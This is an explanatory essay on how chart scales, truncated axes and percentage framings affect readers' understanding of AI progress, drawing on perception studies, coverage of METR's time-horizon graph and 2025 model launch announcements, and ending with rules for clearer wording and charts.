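A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal ratios, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as from 10 to 100. Steady doubling appears as a straight line on this axis, while on a linear axis it appears as a curve that stays near zero for a long time and then rises steeply.

During the pandemic, newspapers printed both linear and logarithmic graphs. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 US residents the same death counts on one of the two scales. When asked which of two weeks had more deaths, 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group. The logarithmic group also made worse predictions and had different policy preferences.

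The choice of scale may not reliably affect opinions. In a survey experiment in Canada, Sevi, Aviña and colleagues (2020) found that showing COVID-19 cases on a logarithmic rather than a linear scale did not affect citizens' support for confinement. People can misread a graph without changing their minds about policy, perhaps because they already have other information.

Scientific training only partly protects readers from misreading logarithmic scales. In *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018) surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America, 623 of whom finished the survey. Overall, 93% interpreted graphs correctly when both axes were linear, compared with 56% when both were logarithmic.

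Participants in these experiments mostly answered questions about amounts and shapes. A logarithmic axis is still better for seeing whether a growth rate has changed, which is often the question about AI. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, first shows METR's time horizons on a linear axis, then switches to a logarithmic one because the faster trend since 2024 is easier to see there.

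### METR's graph in the news

Fox thinks a policymaker with time to track only one indicator should arguably choose METR's chart. The chart's audience extends far beyond policymakers. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin notes that people have reposted it endlessly on social media, and cites a Google DeepMind engineer who called it many people's first introduction to the case that AI will matter a great deal.

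In January, METR (2026), written by one of the original paper's main authors, tried to correct some misinterpretations of time horizons. It said that many people had overstated the precision of the measurements and drawn conclusions the evidence didn't fully support. A common mistake was to think the time horizon is how long an AI can work on its own.

A month later, the result for Claude Opus 4.6 set off a new round of alarm. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a Sky News report, says the result had "turned the dial from feverish to panicked" and that AI was getting "twice as good" about every seven months. The same report includes the correction that the graph shows the length of the tasks doubling.

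The report then explains that a model fails half the time on tasks as long as its headline horizon, and that small changes to the tests could have changed the result. Joel Becker of METR told Sky News that he and his colleagues were "increasingly nervous" about their measurements. He was still just as worried about AI, and had stopped paying into a pension because of the trend.

Another METR staff member, Sydney Von Arx, told *MIT Technology Review* that people were "reading too much into the graph". Thompson, who quotes her, thinks the problem is the graph's fame, since a chart that becomes a meme loses precision as it grows more popular.

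In November, *MIT Technology Review* returned to the subject when METR updated the graph. According to Newsroom America's summary of the article, the magazine said that people had often misinterpreted the original plot because its measures are complex. It put more weight on how far progress on tasks that a program can check carries over to work where success is harder to define. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the article, welcomed METR's more open-ended tasks and wasn't surprised that models did worse on them.

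Even careful coverage can leave readers with different numbers. Sky News reported that task lengths double every seven months, and Newsroom America reported every four. The first rate implies growth of about 3.3-fold a year, and the second 8-fold. Such differences usually arise because analysts fit the trend to different periods, but a reader who sees one figure in February and the other in November could easily think that progress had sped up.

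The unit used to report growth also affects how fast progress seems. *METR Time Horizons* describes growth of about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024. This is an increase from about 1.6 to 3.3 doublings per year, so the rate doubled, but a reader who sees only the fold figures might conclude that progress had become three times as fast.

Critics have also asked which chart should get the most attention. METR publishes a version for an 80% success rate, which shows much shorter horizons. Fox notes that growth in this version is still exponential, but that the evidence of a recent speed-up is more ambiguous. Witkin would have led with results on the half of METR's tasks that most resemble messy real work, where no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. He doubts that chart would have had the same impact. One of his readers replied that the hours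 on the axis hardly matter, because the graph is famous for its straight line.

That reply holds for the claim that horizons are growing exponentially, but not for claims about which jobs AI can do. Naam objects to forecasts that take the hours literally. He calculates that the AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of rapid progress, gives 80% horizons more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google have found on their internal work.

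### Scales and axes in launch announcements

Three launches from 2025 show how much the choice of presentation can do.

OpenAI (2025) wrote in *Introducing GPT-5* that when the model reasoned first, its answers were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. According to the underlying figures in the system card, the share of answers with at least one major factual error fell from 22.0% to 4.8%, a drop of about 17 points. Both versions are accurate and describe a large gain, but the percentage reduction alone favours the new model because it doesn't show users that roughly one answer in 20 still had a major error.

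For coding, the same announcement gave plain scores on SWE-bench Verified, 74.9% for GPT-5 and 69.1% for o3. Measured as a reduction in failures, the gain is only 19%. A chart in the launch video also drew the bar for GPT-5 without reasoning, at 52.8%, taller than o3's bar at 69.1%, which made the new model look better where it was worse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "mega chart screwup", and the company's website had a correct version.

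Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.5 included a bar chart of the same benchmark with an axis that began at about 70%. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2%. The shortened axis made the Opus bar about one and a half times as tall as the Sonnet bar, though Opus's score was only 5% higher and its failure rate was 16% lower. Shortening the axis favours whichever model leads, in this case Anthropic's own, but it also helps readers see a difference that would be hard to see on a full axis.

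Labels don't fully undo this effect. *Truncating bar graphs persistently misleads viewers* (Yang, Vargas Restrepo and colleagues, 2021) reports five studies in which people judged differences to be larger when the axis didn't start at zero. About 84% of participants showed the effect, and it persisted after the researchers explained it to them.

Google's announcement of Gemini 3 Pro reported accuracy, which made one of the model's gains look modest. The model scored 91.9% on GPQA Diamond, up 5.5 points from Gemini 2.5 Pro's 86.4%. Describing the same gain as "40% fewer errors" would have been more striking, so the choice of scale helped Google's rivals more than Google. Google also advertised an Elo rating of 1501 on a leaderboard of users' votes, about 50 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro. Few readers could have worked out from the rating that users would prefer the new model's answer about 57%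 of the time.

Developers sometimes choose the scale that makes a gain look smaller. In September 2026, Anthropic used the phrase "a small increase" for a change that removed 83% of the failures on its Firefox test. A small-sounding gain may reassure readers of a document about dangerous abilities, but it would not help a product launch.

### Rules for wording and charts

1. **Give both scores with any ratio.** "Answers with a major factual error fell from 22.0% to 4.8%" lets readers work out the drop in points and the cut in errors for themselves. In *Effects of presenting the baseline risk when communicating absolute and relative risk reductions*, Natter and Berry (2005) found that the advantage of the relative format largely disappeared when people also saw the starting risk. CONSORT, the main reporting standard for medical trials, recommends giving both absolute and relative effects for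 yes-or-no outcomes.

2. **Don't rely on "one more success per 100 tasks".** It looks like plain language, but in the review by Akl and colleagues, people understood the medical equivalent less well than either a relative or an absolute reduction.

3. **Start bars at zero.** If the gap between 98% and 99% is then too small to see, plot the error rates instead. Bars of 2% and 1% can both start at zero and still show that errors halved. The label should give the accuracies too, or readers may think the older model was poor.

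4. **Explain a logarithmic axis on the chart itself.** A note such as "each step up means tasks ten times as long" tells readers what the distance represents. Romano and colleagues recommend a linear graph, or both versions together. Two versions are better for AI trends, since the linear one shows amounts and the logarithmic one shows changes in the growth rate.

5. **Name the model used for comparison and its release date.** GPT-5 was a large step from GPT-4 and a small one from o3. This rule rests on that case and others like it, since no experiment has tested it.

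6. **Show which results a trend line leaves out.** Cotra and Denain do this in their chart of OpenAI's pretraining loss, where a hollow square marks the internal model they excluded from the fit. The caption also gives the two yearly falls next to their ratio.

7. **Say when a test is nearly full.** "The score rose by one point, and the test has room for only two more" prevents a reader from taking a small gain as a sign that AI has stalled. If the same models differ clearly on a harder test, that result belongs in the same paragraph.
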